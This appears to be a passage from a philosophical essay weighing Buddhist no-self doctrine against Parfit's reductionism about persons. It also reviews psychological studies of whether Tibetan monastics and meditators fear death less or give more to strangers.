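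The philosopher Dignāga, who lived around the end of the fifth century CE, took the search for what minds have not made up beyond the *dharmas*. He rejected shared properties too, because the relation between a property and the things that have it seemed as obscure as the relation between a chariot and its parts. Only unique, momentary particulars remained, and no general word could describe them. His school then had to explain how anyone uses the word "cow" if cows have nothing in common. It answered that "cow" means "not non-cow", so speakers learn what to exclude without grasping a common nature. Siderits thinks a reductionist should accept the consequences, which he presents as a world of indescribable particulars, two levels of truth and a theory of meaning without universals.

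Parfit could reasonably decline Siderits's demand. Someone can agree with him that the word "alive" does not matter once we know the facts about the unconscious brother, without holding any view about what ultimately exists. The demand applies mainly to people who want to say that persons are unreal and to draw comfort from that.

### If nothing is ultimately real

Buddhists of the Madhyamaka school, which goes back to Nāgārjuna in about the second century CE, thought that the Abhidharma philosophers had not taken their analysis far enough. They held that all things are empty, meaning that nothing has its nature in its own right. If so, there are no *dharmas* and no final list of what exists. According to May's (2004) review of *Personal Identity and Buddhist Philosophy*, Siderits answers Parfit's critics in the first half of the book with arguments from early Buddhism and the Abhidharma,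 and in the second half he uses Madhyamaka arguments against reductionism.

Coseru sums up Siderits's interpretation as "the ultimate truth is that there is no ultimate truth." The sentence is consistent if the first "ultimate truth" means what a person must finally realise, and the second means a statement that is true independently of human concepts and interests.

Reductionism then loses the support Siderits said it needed. The events that compose persons are partly constructions too, so nobody can argue that persons matter less because the events are more real. This does not restore the self, however. A Madhyamaka philosopher can still say that a person is a changing series, and that people suffer less when they see this, as long as he claims only that this is a good description for human purposes.

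The reason for going further is again practical. According to May, Siderits treats the pursuit of ultimate truth as a subtle form of the sense of "I", and so as one more thing to let go of. Siderits also admits a difficulty with this view, which is that somebody has to construct and defend the case for emptiness, and defending a position is the kind of self-assertion that is supposed to hinder enlightenment.

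The difference between the schools affects what counts as evidence, because Tibetan monks study Madhyamaka as the highest Buddhist philosophy. A study of how they feel about death is therefore not quite a study of people who hold Parfit's view.

### Eliminating persons, or keeping them

Monima Chadha, in *Eliminating Selves and Persons* (2021), reads the Buddhist philosophers as getting rid of persons as well as selves, in order to reduce suffering. People would then have to rethink, and perhaps partly give up, praise and blame, compensation and much of their self-concern. She offers this as an alternative worth taking seriously, but does not argue that anyone should adopt it.

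Chadha and Siderits both judge the idea of a person by its effect on suffering, so part of their disagreement is empirical. Siderits concedes that using the word "person" regularly has dire consequences, while words like "house" and "forest" are fairly harmless, but he still thinks using it does more good than harm. Neither of them has measured the effect on suffering, and it would be hard to find people who live without the idea of a person to compare with everyone else.

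The Personalists, whom Vasubandhu opposed, agreed that there is no lasting self, but held that a person is real and neither identical with the aggregates nor distinct from them. Similarly, a fire depends on its fuel without being the fuel. Siderits considers this view incoherent, because a real person would have to be one or the other. The Personalists thought the alternative was worse, because if a living being were only a name for its parts, killing an ox would be no different from breaking a clay ox.

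Coseru defends them with an argument about consciousness. He adopts Dignāga's theory that every conscious state presents an object, has a subjective side and is aware of itself as it occurs. A burning or stinging pain is always a pain for someone, even before a mind reflects on it. If Coseru is right, a description of the series that mentioned no subject would be incomplete, and persons would fail the test that mobs pass. He concludes that persons are real in a way that chariots and forests are not.

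In the 2015 edition, Siderits considers a related argument by the philosopher Trenton Merricks. Merricks argues that we need not believe in statues, because a statue does nothing that its atoms are not already doing. But he holds that people, because they are conscious, do things that their atoms do not already do. A person would then be the kind of whole that escapes step 2 of the argument about chariots. Siderits agrees that persons would be irreducible if Merricks were right. He doubts that Merricks is right, because nobody has explained how a whole could act on its own parts, and because he thinks an account of what mental states do can explain them without adding a person.

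Coseru's argument also proves less than the Personalists wanted. It supports a subject for each experience while it occurs, but does not show that the same subject lasts until the next day. Dignāga himself thought that only momentary particulars were ultimately real. The argument is a serious problem for the claim that a complete description of a life could be impersonal, but Parfit's conclusions about survival could still be true even if the argument is sound.

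Siderits is willing to accept far-reaching consequences of the impersonal view. Coseru remarks that it may require him to accept a "Robo-Buddha", since on this view neither an experiencing subject nor an inner realm of experience ultimately exists.

### The Buddha's own discourses

Davis, in *The Scope for Wisdom*, denies that the Buddha of the early discourses was a reductionist. Nāgasena compares a person to a chariot and Parfit compares a person to a nation, and both view these things from outside. A chariot has no experience of its own. Davis argues that the Buddha describes experience as it is for the one who has it. The five aggregates are aspects of that experience, not a list of what a human being consists of. Nobody could discover from within experience that a person is nothing more than the aggregates, and the Buddha never states this premise.

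In one discourse the Buddha calls both the view that there is a self and the view that there is no self "a thicket of views". Davis interprets this as rejecting the question of whether a self exists, on the grounds that no experience gives a legitimate basis for saying that it does, and nobody can step outside experience to establish that it does not.

Davis accepts that later texts, such as Nāgasena's dialogue with the king, contain evidence of reductionism. Siderits classes that dialogue as early Buddhism because it seems free of partisan scholastic positions, although he thinks its author wrote in the scholastic period. Siderits's case about early Buddhism therefore relies on a text that Davis considers later. Davis relies on historical work that he admits is controversial. If Davis is right, Parfit should have written that Vasubandhu, rather than the Buddha, would have agreed with him.

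Davis's reading also suggests that Buddhism might change people through mindfulness rather than argument. He finds no place in the early discourses where the Buddha infers how to live from the claim that there is ultimately no self. He does find mindfulness, which he takes to mean attending to states such as greed and hatred so fully that their unpleasantness becomes obvious. A meditator who has grown calmer about death may have done so mostly through years of this practice, with little help from a theory of persons.

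Hanner is more concerned that scholars who adopt Parfit's categories tend to dwell on how Buddhists take the person apart and neglect how they put the person together again. These scholars also look to no-self to support their ethics and overlook how it makes ethics harder. This complaint applies less to Siderits than to most, because so much of his account explains why the convention is worth keeping. But he developed ironic engagement to solve a problem in modern Western ethics, so it is his own suggestion about what a Buddhist could say.

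Hanner also reports that Steven Collins, whose translations Parfit used, thought in 1985 that Parfit's view was very close to the Buddhist one, even as ordinary believers lived it. By 1997 Collins doubted that Buddhists were fully reductionist, because they need conventional truth, which includes persons, to describe reality completely. Robert Ellis, whom Hanner also cites, thinks the resemblance is superficial. Parfit asked what makes someone the same person over time, which is a question of fact. According to Ellis, the Buddha was concerned with what people identify with, which depends on their desires and beliefs. A philosopher could answer Parfit's question perfectly and still identify with his body and reputation as much as before.

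### How far the two views agree

Parfit and the Buddhists Siderits describes would agree about whether a traveller survives when a machine copies him and his replica wakes up on Mars. Once we know what the machine copied and how, there is nothing more to discover. For Parfit, Relation R then settles what matters. On Siderits's account, a Buddhist would have to ask whether people would suffer less if they made a practice of regarding their replicas as themselves.

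Parfit and Siderits differ less about whether persons exist than about self-concern. Parfit said that persons exist because of the way we talk, which is close to what Siderits means by calling them conventionally real. But Siderits gives Buddhists a definite reason to keep a moderate degree of self-concern. On his reading, a Buddhist who saves for her old age and looks both ways before crossing the road is acting as the doctrine recommends, but if she also lies awake dreading dying, she has not yet fully taken the doctrine in.

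## Does disbelief in a self give a reason to care less about survival?

On Siderits's account, a Buddhist can save for her old age and still have no reason to dread dying. Whether no-self supports this attitude depends on what reasons people have for caring about their futures and whether those reasons require a self. Parfit treated this as a separate question from how people feel. After he became a reductionist, he cared less about his own future, but still far more than about a stranger's, and he did not think either fact showed which attitude was right.

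### The Extreme and Moderate Claims

A woman who hears that somebody will be in pain next week has a reason to prevent it if she can. If she then learns that she will be the one in pain, most people would say that she has an additional reason. Parfit considers two views about this additional reason for "special concern":

- The Extreme Claim: if reductionism is true, nobody has any such additional reason.
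- The Moderate Claim: even if reductionism is true, Relation R gives each person some additional reason to care about his or her own future.

The philosopher John Perry comes close to the Extreme Claim. He thinks a person has no more reason to prevent her own future pain than a stranger's, unless her pain would interfere with her present projects. Richard Swinburne, who believes in a further fact, thinks that if there were none, people ought to be indifferent to whether they live or die.

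Parfit could not decide between the two claims. A man who believes in souls may think that only the survival of his soul gives him a reason for special concern about his future. If he stops believing in souls, he can keep this view and conclude that he has no such reason. Parfit had once answered that psychological continuity could take on the importance the soul's survival had, as the moon dominates the sky after sunset. He withdraws this answer in *Reasons and Persons* because the man can reply that night is still not day, and that continuity does not give him the reason a soul would have.

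Another defence of the Moderate Claim is that parents have special reasons to care about the children they love without being identical to them, so perhaps Relation R gives a similar reason. Parfit calls this a bad argument too. Someone who accepts the Extreme Claim will ask why a parent should care now about what happens to the child later, which repeats the original puzzle. Parents also don't anticipate a child's pain in the way they anticipate their own, and perhaps only a deep further fact could justify anticipation.

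When Parfit calls both claims defensible, he means that he has found no argument that refutes either. According to Perrett (2002), in *Personal identity, minimalism, and Madhyamaka*, Parfit favoured the Moderate Claim. He later moved a little towards the Extreme Claim, at least in doubting that reductionists could justify punishment as deserved.

Parfit did think he could establish a narrower claim. The psychological connections between a person now and the same person later usually weaken over long periods, so he argues that she may care less about the distant parts of her life. On his view, it is not irrational for her to mind a day of pain in forty years less than a day of pain tomorrow. An opponent may object that both days are equally parts of her future. Parfit replies that this does not require her to care about them equally. The birds outside his window share an ancestor with him,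 so in one sense they are as much his relatives as his own children are, but it does not follow that he should leave them equal shares of his money.

Parfit's argument gives a woman of forty some reason to mind less about missing her eighties, but hardly any to mind less about missing next month, because her connections to next month are nearly as strong as her connections to tomorrow. Wilkinson (2023), in *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy*, suggests that people who fear death may mainly fear losing the near future. If so, the argument gives them little reason to fear death less. It also only permits people to care less about their distant future, since caring equally about every part of one's life is not irrational either.

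### Suffering without an owner

The eighth-century Indian monk Śāntideva drew a more demanding conclusion from no-self. In the eighth chapter of his *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a guide for people who have vowed to free all beings from suffering, he argues that nobody is entitled to put their own suffering first. Harris (2018), in *Altruism in the charnel ground*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

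1. Other people's pain feels as bad to them as ours does to us. Its badness gives everyone some reason to remove it, whoever has it.
2. Anyone who gives priority to his own pain should be able to point to a relevant difference between himself and others.
3. The most promising difference is that his future pain will belong to him.
4. No lasting self exists to own it. A person is a series of events and a collection of parts, and is no more real than a garland or an army.
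5. Nothing therefore justifies the priority, and he should try to remove everyone's pain.

Luis Gómez's version of the central verse, in the Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.102*, begins: "All sorrow without exception lacks a possessor."

Śāntideva uses no-self only at step 4, to remove an excuse for partiality. The reason to do anything about pain comes from step 1. He considers the objection that if nobody exists to suffer, nobody need prevent suffering, and answers that everyone agrees suffering should be prevented. Harris thinks that every argument has to stop at some premise and that nothing more basic could support this one. But if someone did deny it, Śāntideva could not use no-self to answer them.

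### Caring less about oneself or more about others

Suppose a man gives his own future pain ten times the weight he gives a stranger's. If Śāntideva is right, the man should give them equal weight. He could do this by caring less about his own pain or more about the stranger's, and no-self is compatible with either. Śāntideva recommends more care for others from the start: "I must protect them as I do myself." He also acknowledges the alternative, saying that if we need not remove suffering, we need not remove our own either. As Harris points out, a person could accept the Extreme Claim and care about nobody's future.

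The choice makes a great difference to survival. Someone who lowers his self-concern may neglect his health, while someone who raises his concern for others still looks after himself as carefully as before when nobody else is affected, but would no longer save his own life at the cost of two others. He also has much more reason than before to prevent strangers from dying, at least where their deaths would bring suffering or loss of happiness, since Śāntideva's argument bears on survival only through its effects on these. Someone who has vowed to free all beings from suffering could still use a long life to help many of them.

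### Reasons that never needed a self

The philosopher Susan Wolf objected to Parfit in 1986 that people's concern for persons does not rest on a theory of what persons are. Harris explains her point with the Buddhist chariot. People could have had a word for ten-second stretches of a chariot, or for an arrangement with the wheels on top of the carriage, but they have a word for the usual arrangement because it gets them places quickly. They have similarly practical reasons to care about whole persons. A ten-second stretch of a human being cannot build a friendship or carry out a long project, so anyone who cared about such stretches instead would be making a practical mistake rather than a metaphysical one.

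Wolf thinks it would also be a mistake to let concern follow Relation R. If people cared about each other only as far as strong psychological connections reached, the parents of a small child would not care much about the adult she would become. A husband's commitment to his wife would lapse once she had changed enough. Much of the value of such commitments is that they last through these changes.

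Parfit replied that this concern remains irrational because it arises from a false belief in a further fact. Harris disagrees, arguing that a person may choose to care about her whole life because of what a whole life makes possible, without believing anything false about it. He also thinks that Wolf's point gives her a good reason for special concern, because she has started projects that her future self can finish and has friendships that will continue.

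Śāntideva could answer that other people also have projects, and that their suffering is just as bad as hers. But he could say the same to somebody who believes in souls. If everyone's suffering is equally bad, it is hard to see why sharing a soul with a future sufferer should matter so much. As Harris observes, whether people ought to be impartial would then have little to do with whether reductionism is true.

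Siderits's theory of why people treat a causal series as one person would give no-self a larger role. If people do this only to reduce pain, they should stop whenever stopping would reduce pain more. Harris replies that the convention has other uses. A woman who thinks of her future self as herself is more likely to floss her teeth, but also to develop her musical talent.

### The charnel ground

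Harris finds an answer to Wolf in the verses before Śāntideva's argument. In about forty of them, Śāntideva imagines sitting among rotting corpses in a charnel ground. He reminds a lover how he once longed to see a woman's veiled face, and tells him to look now that vultures have uncovered it. He calls a village a charnel ground crowded with moving corpses. In other verses he says that wealth and fame do not last, and that seeing the people we love only makes us want them more.

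If ordinary life is like this, the richness of persons' lives cannot justify concern for them. The only remaining reason to treat a series as one person would be to prevent pain, and Siderits's argument would then succeed. Harris concludes that Śāntideva's case becomes more plausible if one accepts Buddhist claims about impermanence and suffering as well as no-self. He thinks Wolf's objection probably works against Parfit, whose argument includes no such claims about impermanence and suffering.

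This defends Śāntideva, but it makes no-self less important. Someone who believed in a lasting self but thought every human pursuit was a brief distraction from death would also have a reason to care less about prolonging her life. Much of the reason for detachment therefore seems to come from the bleak view of life, which readers can reject while accepting everything Parfit says about identity. A friendship that ends in grief may have been well worth having, and the corpses are no evidence against this.

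### Would anything still matter?

Mark Johnston, as Hidalgo (2024) explains in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism*, objects to Parfit's inference from what a person consists in to what matters. Parfit held that personal identity consists in other facts, such as facts about psychological continuity, and inferred that only those other facts can matter and that identity does not. But suppose that all facts consist in facts about fundamental particles. By the same reasoning, only the particles could matter. Since particles do not matter in themselves, nothing would matter at all. Johnston thinks the mistake is to assume that a whole cannot have a value its parts lack. A painting can be valuable for its own sake even though the paint and canvas are not. According to Perrett, Johnston reverses Parfit's argument and holds that the facts in which identity consists matter because identity does.

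Parfit replied by limiting his principle. Someone who knows that there is a small group of trees on a hill learns nothing new about the hill when she is told there is a copse on it. Parfit thought that facts about identity likewise only redescribe facts about bodies and minds. But a scientist who knew everything about the particles in a man's body would still have a lot to learn about the man, so the principle does not apply to particles. Johnston answered that nobody could find out that reductionism is true just by thinking about concepts. Hidalgo agrees, and points out that Parfit himself appealed to the lack of evidence for reincarnation. Parfit may still have a reply. He needs evidence to rule out souls, but once he has ruled them out, whether to call what remains the same person may be only a matter of words.

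Hidalgo thinks Parfit's reply fails and recommends Siderits's Buddhist reductionism instead. On that view, wholes do not ultimately exist, so no fact ultimately consists in other facts, and Buddhists do not need the principle Johnston attacked. Hidalgo also answers a revised objection, that nothing matters if only *dharmas* ultimately exist and these are simple items like wetness or heat. He replies that pain and pleasure are *dharmas* too. He asks readers to imagine keeping their friends, knowledge and achievements but never feeling pleasure again. Nearly everyone would think such a life much worse, and he concludes that pleasure has value in itself. Like Siderits, he values the practice of treating a series as a person only for its results, just as doctors have reason to accept germ theory because it helps them treat patients better than the theory of humours did.

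The revised objection therefore fails, because a world of *dharmas* would still contain pain and pleasure. But a similar thought experiment raises a problem for Hidalgo's view. Most people would think their lives much worse if they kept every pleasure but lost their friends, yet on his view friendship cannot matter in itself, because it requires persons. Rights and promises require persons too, and he accepts that only impersonal reasons would remain.

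Buddhists might also disagree with him about pleasure. Some of them prized a meditative state in which all mental activity, including pleasure, stops. Hidalgo suggests that they may have thought it more important to avoid suffering than to feel pleasure. He concludes only that the Buddhist version answers Johnston better than Parfit's does, though it may have other serious problems.

Johnston also defended minimalism, the general view that ordinary practices do not need a metaphysical justification. Perrett finds a similar view in one branch of Madhyamaka. Candrakīrti, a philosopher of that branch, held that we should take things to exist in the way people commonly speak of them, "because the Buddha did not argue with the world over these matters." On this reading, concern for oneself never depended on deep facts about the self, so a philosopher who shows that there are no such facts does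 not undermine it. People may still criticise this concern for other reasons.

Perrett places Śāntideva in the same branch, which is awkward because Śāntideva uses no-self to criticise selfishness. Śāntideva could do so consistently if he was answering someone who had appealed to a self to defend putting himself first. His argument would then hardly apply to a person who looks after herself without a theory of why she should.

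### Death and grief

Even if people have good reason to look after themselves, reductionism might still show that death is less bad than they think. Hidalgo sketches an argument for this, building on Parfit's redescription of his own death. If ordinary life is only a series of connected events, it is nothing to fear. After a woman dies, such events continue in other people's lives, and she still influences some of them. Death is therefore similar to ordinary life, so there is little reason to fear it.

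Hidalgo does not claim to defend this argument fully, and the similarity is not very close. Many memories and intentions connect a person to her life next week, and a friend's memories of her are a poor substitute. According to the Moderate Claim, those connections are what give her a reason to care about next week. Hidalgo also allows that a death may make the world worse, even if nobody ultimately exists to suffer the loss.

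Wilkinson discusses two further doubts about whether Parfit's view ought to console anyone. Patrick Hummel objects that if Parfit only redescribes death, then by taking comfort in this he seems to treat language as more important than reality. Parfit could reply that the new description removes a false belief about what death destroys, but that would comfort only people who held the belief. The other doubt is that someone who believes a long life contains a succession of selves might feel that she is going to die several times instead of once.

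The reasoning works less well for grief. When the novelist Joyce Carol Oates's husband died, Parfit wrote to her that when someone he loved had died, he found it helpful to think that she was not less real because she was not real now, just as people in New Zealand are not less real because they are not here. This thought comes from his view of time, not from reductionism. Oates remarked that some people would find such a letter unfeeling, though to Parfit it was logical. Wilkinson adds that people living far from those they love can also be very unhappy.

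Reductionism seems not to address what people grieve for. A widow may grieve deeply for a husband who died at the end of a long life, or whose illness had made death welcome. She has lost her relationship with him, and it does not help to tell her that his death was less bad for him than she supposed. Wilkinson worries that hearing there had never been a lasting person to love could make her lonelier. Perhaps the doctrine could comfort her by making her less attached to the people she loves, but few people would want that kind of comfort.

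Wilkinson also retells two Buddhist stories to suggest that even people who have studied no-self for years find it hard to take comfort in it. In one, the eleventh-century Tibetan yogi Milarepa comes home, finds his mother's bones, and is so overcome with grief that he cannot speak. In the other, Satsujo, a disciple of the Zen master Hakuin in eighteenth-century Japan, weeps loudly for her dead granddaughter. When a neighbour asks why an enlightened woman is mourning, she calls him a baldheaded fool and tells him that her tears are better for the girl than incense, flowers and lamps. But Satsujo does not treat her grief as a failure, and she may have thought that enlightenment gave her no reason to stop grieving.

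### How strong the reason is

The no-self view removes one reason for wanting to survive, which is that death would destroy a self that might otherwise have lasted. Someone who fears death for that reason has good reason to give up that part of her fear. But a mother who wants to live to see her children grow up has a reason that never depended on believing in a lasting self. To show that she ought to care less about her survival as a whole, a philosopher would need a further premise, such as Śāntideva's view that ordinary life cannot satisfy anyone. Without such a premise, a reductionist may care less about her own survival without being irrational, but she may also care about it as much as before.

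Her feelings do not settle which of these attitudes is better. Parfit points out that animals with no special concern for their own futures would have been more likely to die before passing on their genes. Evolution would have given people this concern whether or not it was justified, so they cannot defend it by saying everyone has it. For the same reason, Buddhists who still fear death may have a good argument against fearing it.

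## Do people who accept no-self fear death less?

Parfit reported that his own death seemed less bad to him after he became a reductionist, but this is one man's account of his own feelings. Buddhist philosophers held that people fear death because they have the illusion of a lasting self, so those who lose the illusion should lose the fear. Psychologists have tested several versions of this prediction. In the most directly relevant study, the people who most firmly denied the self were also the most afraid of losing the self.

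### What Tibetan monastics say about the self

In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) questioned monks and nuns from Tibetan monasteries at Byalkuppe and Mundgod in India, lay Tibetans in northern India, and Bhutanese. They compared these Buddhists with orthodox Hindus from around Varanasi, whose tradition teaches that an unchanging soul passes from life to life, and with Christian and nonreligious Americans recruited online. They also asked thirty senior Tibetan scholars to answer some of the questions as a good Buddhist should.

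In one survey, 520 people rated how much of their present personality, beliefs, values and ambitions they expected to keep after a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with two statements about a core self, one of which was that some essential core "stays exactly the same throughout your life". A partly different group was given a list of ten thoughts, including "There is no self that stays the same across time anyway", and ticked the ones that helped them face death.

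The table sets the average answers beside the results of two further tests, one of fear and one of generosity.

| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Ticked the no-self item | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | no data |
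| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | no data |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Christian Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 | 31.2% |
| The scholars' ideal Buddhist | no data | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 | no data |

The monastics rejected the self more firmly than the other groups, and their answers about a core self were statistically indistinguishable from the scholars' ideal. Some of the monastics' answers look like recited doctrine. All sixty gave a zero for five years ahead, and it is hard to believe that people in religious training expected to keep none of their present beliefs and goals, including Buddhism, for that long.

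The fact that 95 per cent ticked the no-self item is also weaker evidence than it seems. Two thirds of the Hindus ticked it, although Hindus on average firmly believed in a core self. Fewer than half of the lay Tibetans ticked it, although on average they leaned against belief in a core self. Participants could tick as many comforting thoughts as they liked, so perhaps they ticked some that they only half believed. Or the Hindus may have taken the item to mean that personalities change, which they accept.

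An earlier paper from the same project has better evidence that the monastics' training did more than teach them what to say. In *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience*, Garfield, Nichols and colleagues (2015) asked people to imagine scientists giving a horse all the typical features of a deer, or giving a tie the features of shoelaces. Hindus and Americans were much more likely to say that the horse was still a horse than that the tie was still a tie, as if animals had a hidden essence and ties did not. Lay Tibetans answered the same way. The gap was much smaller among the monastics, so their philosophical education had at least changed how they thought about horses.

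### Annihilation and the medicine

Nearly 1,600 people completed the Fear of Personal Death scale, which lists thirty-one reasons why dying a year from now might be frightening. Some concern unfulfilled hopes, the effect on family and friends, or punishment in the hereafter. Four concern self-annihilation, including "the loss and destruction of the self". Accepting no-self ought to remove this fear, and the researchers expected the monastics to feel it less than other people. But the monastics averaged 5.74 out of 7 on these four reasons, while no other group averaged more than 3.63.

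The monastics' extra fear was specific to annihilation and did not extend to death in general. On all thirty-one items together, they differed reliably only from the Hindus and from the scholars' ideal. Older people feared annihilation less among the Hindus and the Americans, but the researchers found no such trend in any of the Buddhist groups.

To test generosity, the researchers asked 240 monastics, 240 Hindus and two groups of Americans, about 700 in all, to imagine having a disease that would kill them in six months. They could take a single dose of medicine and live six months longer, or let it go to a stranger with the same disease. They made this choice ten times, as the stranger's potential gain rose from a month or less to more than five years. Among the monastics, 72.1 per cent kept the medicine every time, about twice the proportion of Hindus and more than twice that of either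 American group. Because so many monastics never gave it up, nobody knows how many years for the stranger would have changed their minds. The researchers had expected the monastics to give the medicine away sooner than the others, since Śāntideva and other Buddhist philosophers taught that seeing through the self makes people less selfish.

### Innate and doctrinal self-grasping

Nichols and colleagues do not think the monastics were insincere about no-self. They take their explanation from Tibetan philosophy, which distinguishes two forms of self-grasping, or the sense of being a lasting self. People learn the doctrinal form from a religion or a philosophy, for example by being taught that they have a soul, but they have the innate form without being taught. According to the philosopher Tsongkhapa, good arguments can remove the doctrinal form, but only years of meditation can dislodge the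 innate one. None of the people in the study were long-term meditators. On this account, the monastics' education had changed what they believed about the self, but they still had the innate sense of being one.

Nichols and colleagues think that memory sustains this feeling. A woman remembers her first kiss as something that happened to her, however much she has changed since, and she imagines her future in the same way. They find this sense of identity even in the autobiographies of revered Tibetan teachers. According to Buddhist doctrine, the author of such a book is only a conventional person, but Milarepa clearly describes finding his mother's bones as something that happened to him.

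This explains why monastics might fear annihilation as much as everyone else, but not why they feared it more. The researchers suggest that the doctrine weakens monastics' belief that they will continue into the next life, but not their sense of continuing through this one. A monk would then expect death to end the only self he feels he has, while Christians and Hindus expect their souls to go on.

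Two of the study's results don't fit this explanation well. First, the monastics believed in life after death as strongly as the other religious groups did. They may have thought that somebody would be reborn without feeling that it would be them, which is roughly what Nāgasena taught with his lamp analogy, but the researchers did not report asking about this. The nonreligious Americans are a bigger problem. Presumably they felt like selves too, and many expected nothing after death, so if losing the hope of another life made fear of annihilation so much worse, they should also have been frightened. Their fear of annihilation averaged only 3.33.

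Garfield and colleagues concluded that for someone who wants to be less selfish and less afraid, "a little Buddhism may be worse than none at all." They had reported that Tibetans in general feared annihilation more than Hindus and Americans did, but in the 2018 figures this was true only of the monastics. The lay Tibetans and the Bhutanese, who had much less Buddhist education, were about as afraid as the Christians. If Buddhism did any harm, the harm came from studying a great deal of doctrine with little meditation.

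Monastics also think about death on purpose. For *Re-Examining Death* (2021), an anthropologist who is also a Tibetan doctor spent eighteen months among Tibetan refugees in southern India, including monks at Mundgod. One monk said thinking about death helped him to "internalize the concept of impermanence". An elderly layman said it made him less greedy and less attached. The monastics did not admit to more fear of every kind, as we would expect if reflecting on death made people notice and admit fears that others keep out of mind.

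### Did the monastics misread the scale?

The 5.74 may simply reflect monks misreading the fear scale, though this is only a conjecture and Nichols and colleagues do not raise it. On that scale, 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 meant "totally incorrect", so people who were not afraid had to choose high numbers. The researchers then reversed the scores so that a high number meant more fear. The questions about the core self ran the other way, from 1 for strong disagreement to 7 for strong agreement. A monk who assumed that high numbers meant agreement throughout, and who wanted to deny being afraid, would have chosen ones and twos and been scored as very afraid.

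If the monastics did read the scale backwards, their true average was 2.26, almost the same as the 2.23 that the scholars gave for an ideal Buddhist. The monastics also came close to the scholars' ideal on the core self and on the no-self item, so it would be natural for them to match it here.

There are good reasons to doubt that a mistranslated label led the monastics to read the scale backwards. It would presumably have misled the lay Tibetans and the scholars too, yet their scores were low. About three hundred monastics would have had to make a mistake that two hundred lay people did not. They would also have made it on the other twenty-seven items, where their answers look ordinary. Reversing those answers would make the monastics look unusual there instead, unless the answers were near the middle of the scale.

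The medicine test also counts against the conjecture, because it had no rating scale to misread. Nichols and colleagues treat the agreement between the two tests as a reason to trust both. But people can keep a medicine for reasons other than fear of annihilation. The researchers suggest that the monastics may have thought they would do more good with the time than a stranger would. That would explain why so many of them refused to give up the medicine even when it would have given a stranger five more years of life.

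The result about selfishness is therefore more secure than the result about fear. Even if the monastics were as calm about annihilation as their scholars recommend, they were less willing than Hindus or Americans to give up six months of life for somebody else. Their answers are evidence against the factual premise of the supposed Buddhist precedent, that people who believe in no-self care less about their own survival.

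These findings do not show that the doctrine made anybody more selfish or more afraid, because people are not assigned to monasteries at random, and those who worry about death may be more likely to enter one. The survey method also differed, since the Americans answered online and the others on paper. All the Buddhists belonged to the Tibetan tradition, in exile or in Bhutan, and Nichols and colleagues say that researchers should study other Buddhist traditions and highly experienced meditators before drawing conclusions about Buddhism.

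### Weakening the tie to a future self

Researchers can learn more about causes by changing people's beliefs themselves, as the psychologists Bartels and Urminsky did in a 2011 paper. Some people read about research suggesting that character changes a good deal over time, and others read that it stays stable. They also judged how easily they could think of either two or ten reasons why their identity would stay the same over the next year. Ten reasons are harder to think of than two, and people who notice the difficulty begin to doubt that they will stay the same. Those who came to expect more change were less willing to wait a year for a larger sum of money.

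This agrees with an earlier correlation in Bartels and Rips's *Psychological connectedness and intertemporal choice*. The more connected people felt to their future selves at a given date, the less they discounted benefits arriving by then, such as money or good days at work. Both results fit Parfit's claim that people may rationally care less about the distant parts of their lives, though they concern how people behave, not whether that behaviour is rational.

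*Selfless giving* (Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols, 2013) tested whether people who care less about their future selves give more to strangers. In the first study, 125 people had a one-in-four chance of winning $6 and decided beforehand how much of it to give to the charity Save the Children. Some would receive the money in a week and others in a year. Among those who would wait a year, people who felt less connected to their future selves gave more, though the correlation was modest (−0.26). There was no such correlation among those who would be paid in a week.

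This correlation might arise because some third trait makes people both changeable and generous. In the second study the researchers therefore used Bartels and Urminsky's method on 155 people. Those who had come to expect more change gave more of next year's money to charity, but no more of next week's. The third study repeated this with 140 students, who also made 32 choices between a smaller payment tomorrow and a larger one in a year. Students who expected to change chose the later payment about 18 times on average, compared with nearly 22 times for the others. When they checked, the researchers found no sign that the students gave more because they cared about their reputations or doubted their skill at investing.

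In the last study, sixty-eight people divided an imaginary $155 between a friend or acquaintance now and themselves at a later date, up to fifty years ahead. On average, they gave the other person more when they felt closer to that person than to their future self.

These experiments suggest that caring less about one's own future can lead a person to care more about others, two changes that Parfit had reported together. But people who expected to change were more generous only with money that their future selves would have received, not with next week's money. They also became more eager to have money tomorrow, so part of what the future self lost seems to have gone to the present self.

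By this pattern, the Tibetan monastics should have been exceptionally generous with the medicine, because they felt almost no connection to their future selves and the medicine would have given them only the months from six to twelve. Perhaps they were the least generous because they were stating a doctrine about change, whereas the Americans had come to expect their tastes and values to shift. Or perhaps life is different from money, and someone who would give away four of next year's dollars still wants to be alive next year. The experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because they included no questions about death.

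### Short courses of meditation

If Tsongkhapa was right, researchers should look for the effects of no-self in people who meditate. Much of this research relies on terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against the thought of death, often without noticing. *The effect of meditation on death-thought accessibility and worldview defense* (Park, 2016) describes the usual finding that people who have just been reminded of their own deaths suppress the thought and think less of anyone who criticises their worldview.

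Park and Pyszczynski (2019), in *Reducing defensive responses to thoughts of death*, tested whether meditation weakens people's defensive reactions to thoughts of death. *Contemplative Practice and Responses to Mortality Salience* (Puvia, Simione and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which people had a single short session of meditation training. Afterwards, reminders of death no longer made them defend their worldview more strongly, and they suppressed thoughts of death less. *Meditation and Mindfulness* reports an experiment in Tehran that randomly assigned 127 people to four groups, with or without meditation and with or without a reminder of death. It also found that meditation reduced defences, both immediate and delayed.

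Anālayo, the monk and scholar who compared the versions of Nāgasena's dialogue, also ran a randomised trial of brief mindfulness practices with Medvedev and colleagues, *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* (2022). According to *Embracing change*, a later study of attitudes to death, the training reduced people's explicit fear of death and dying.

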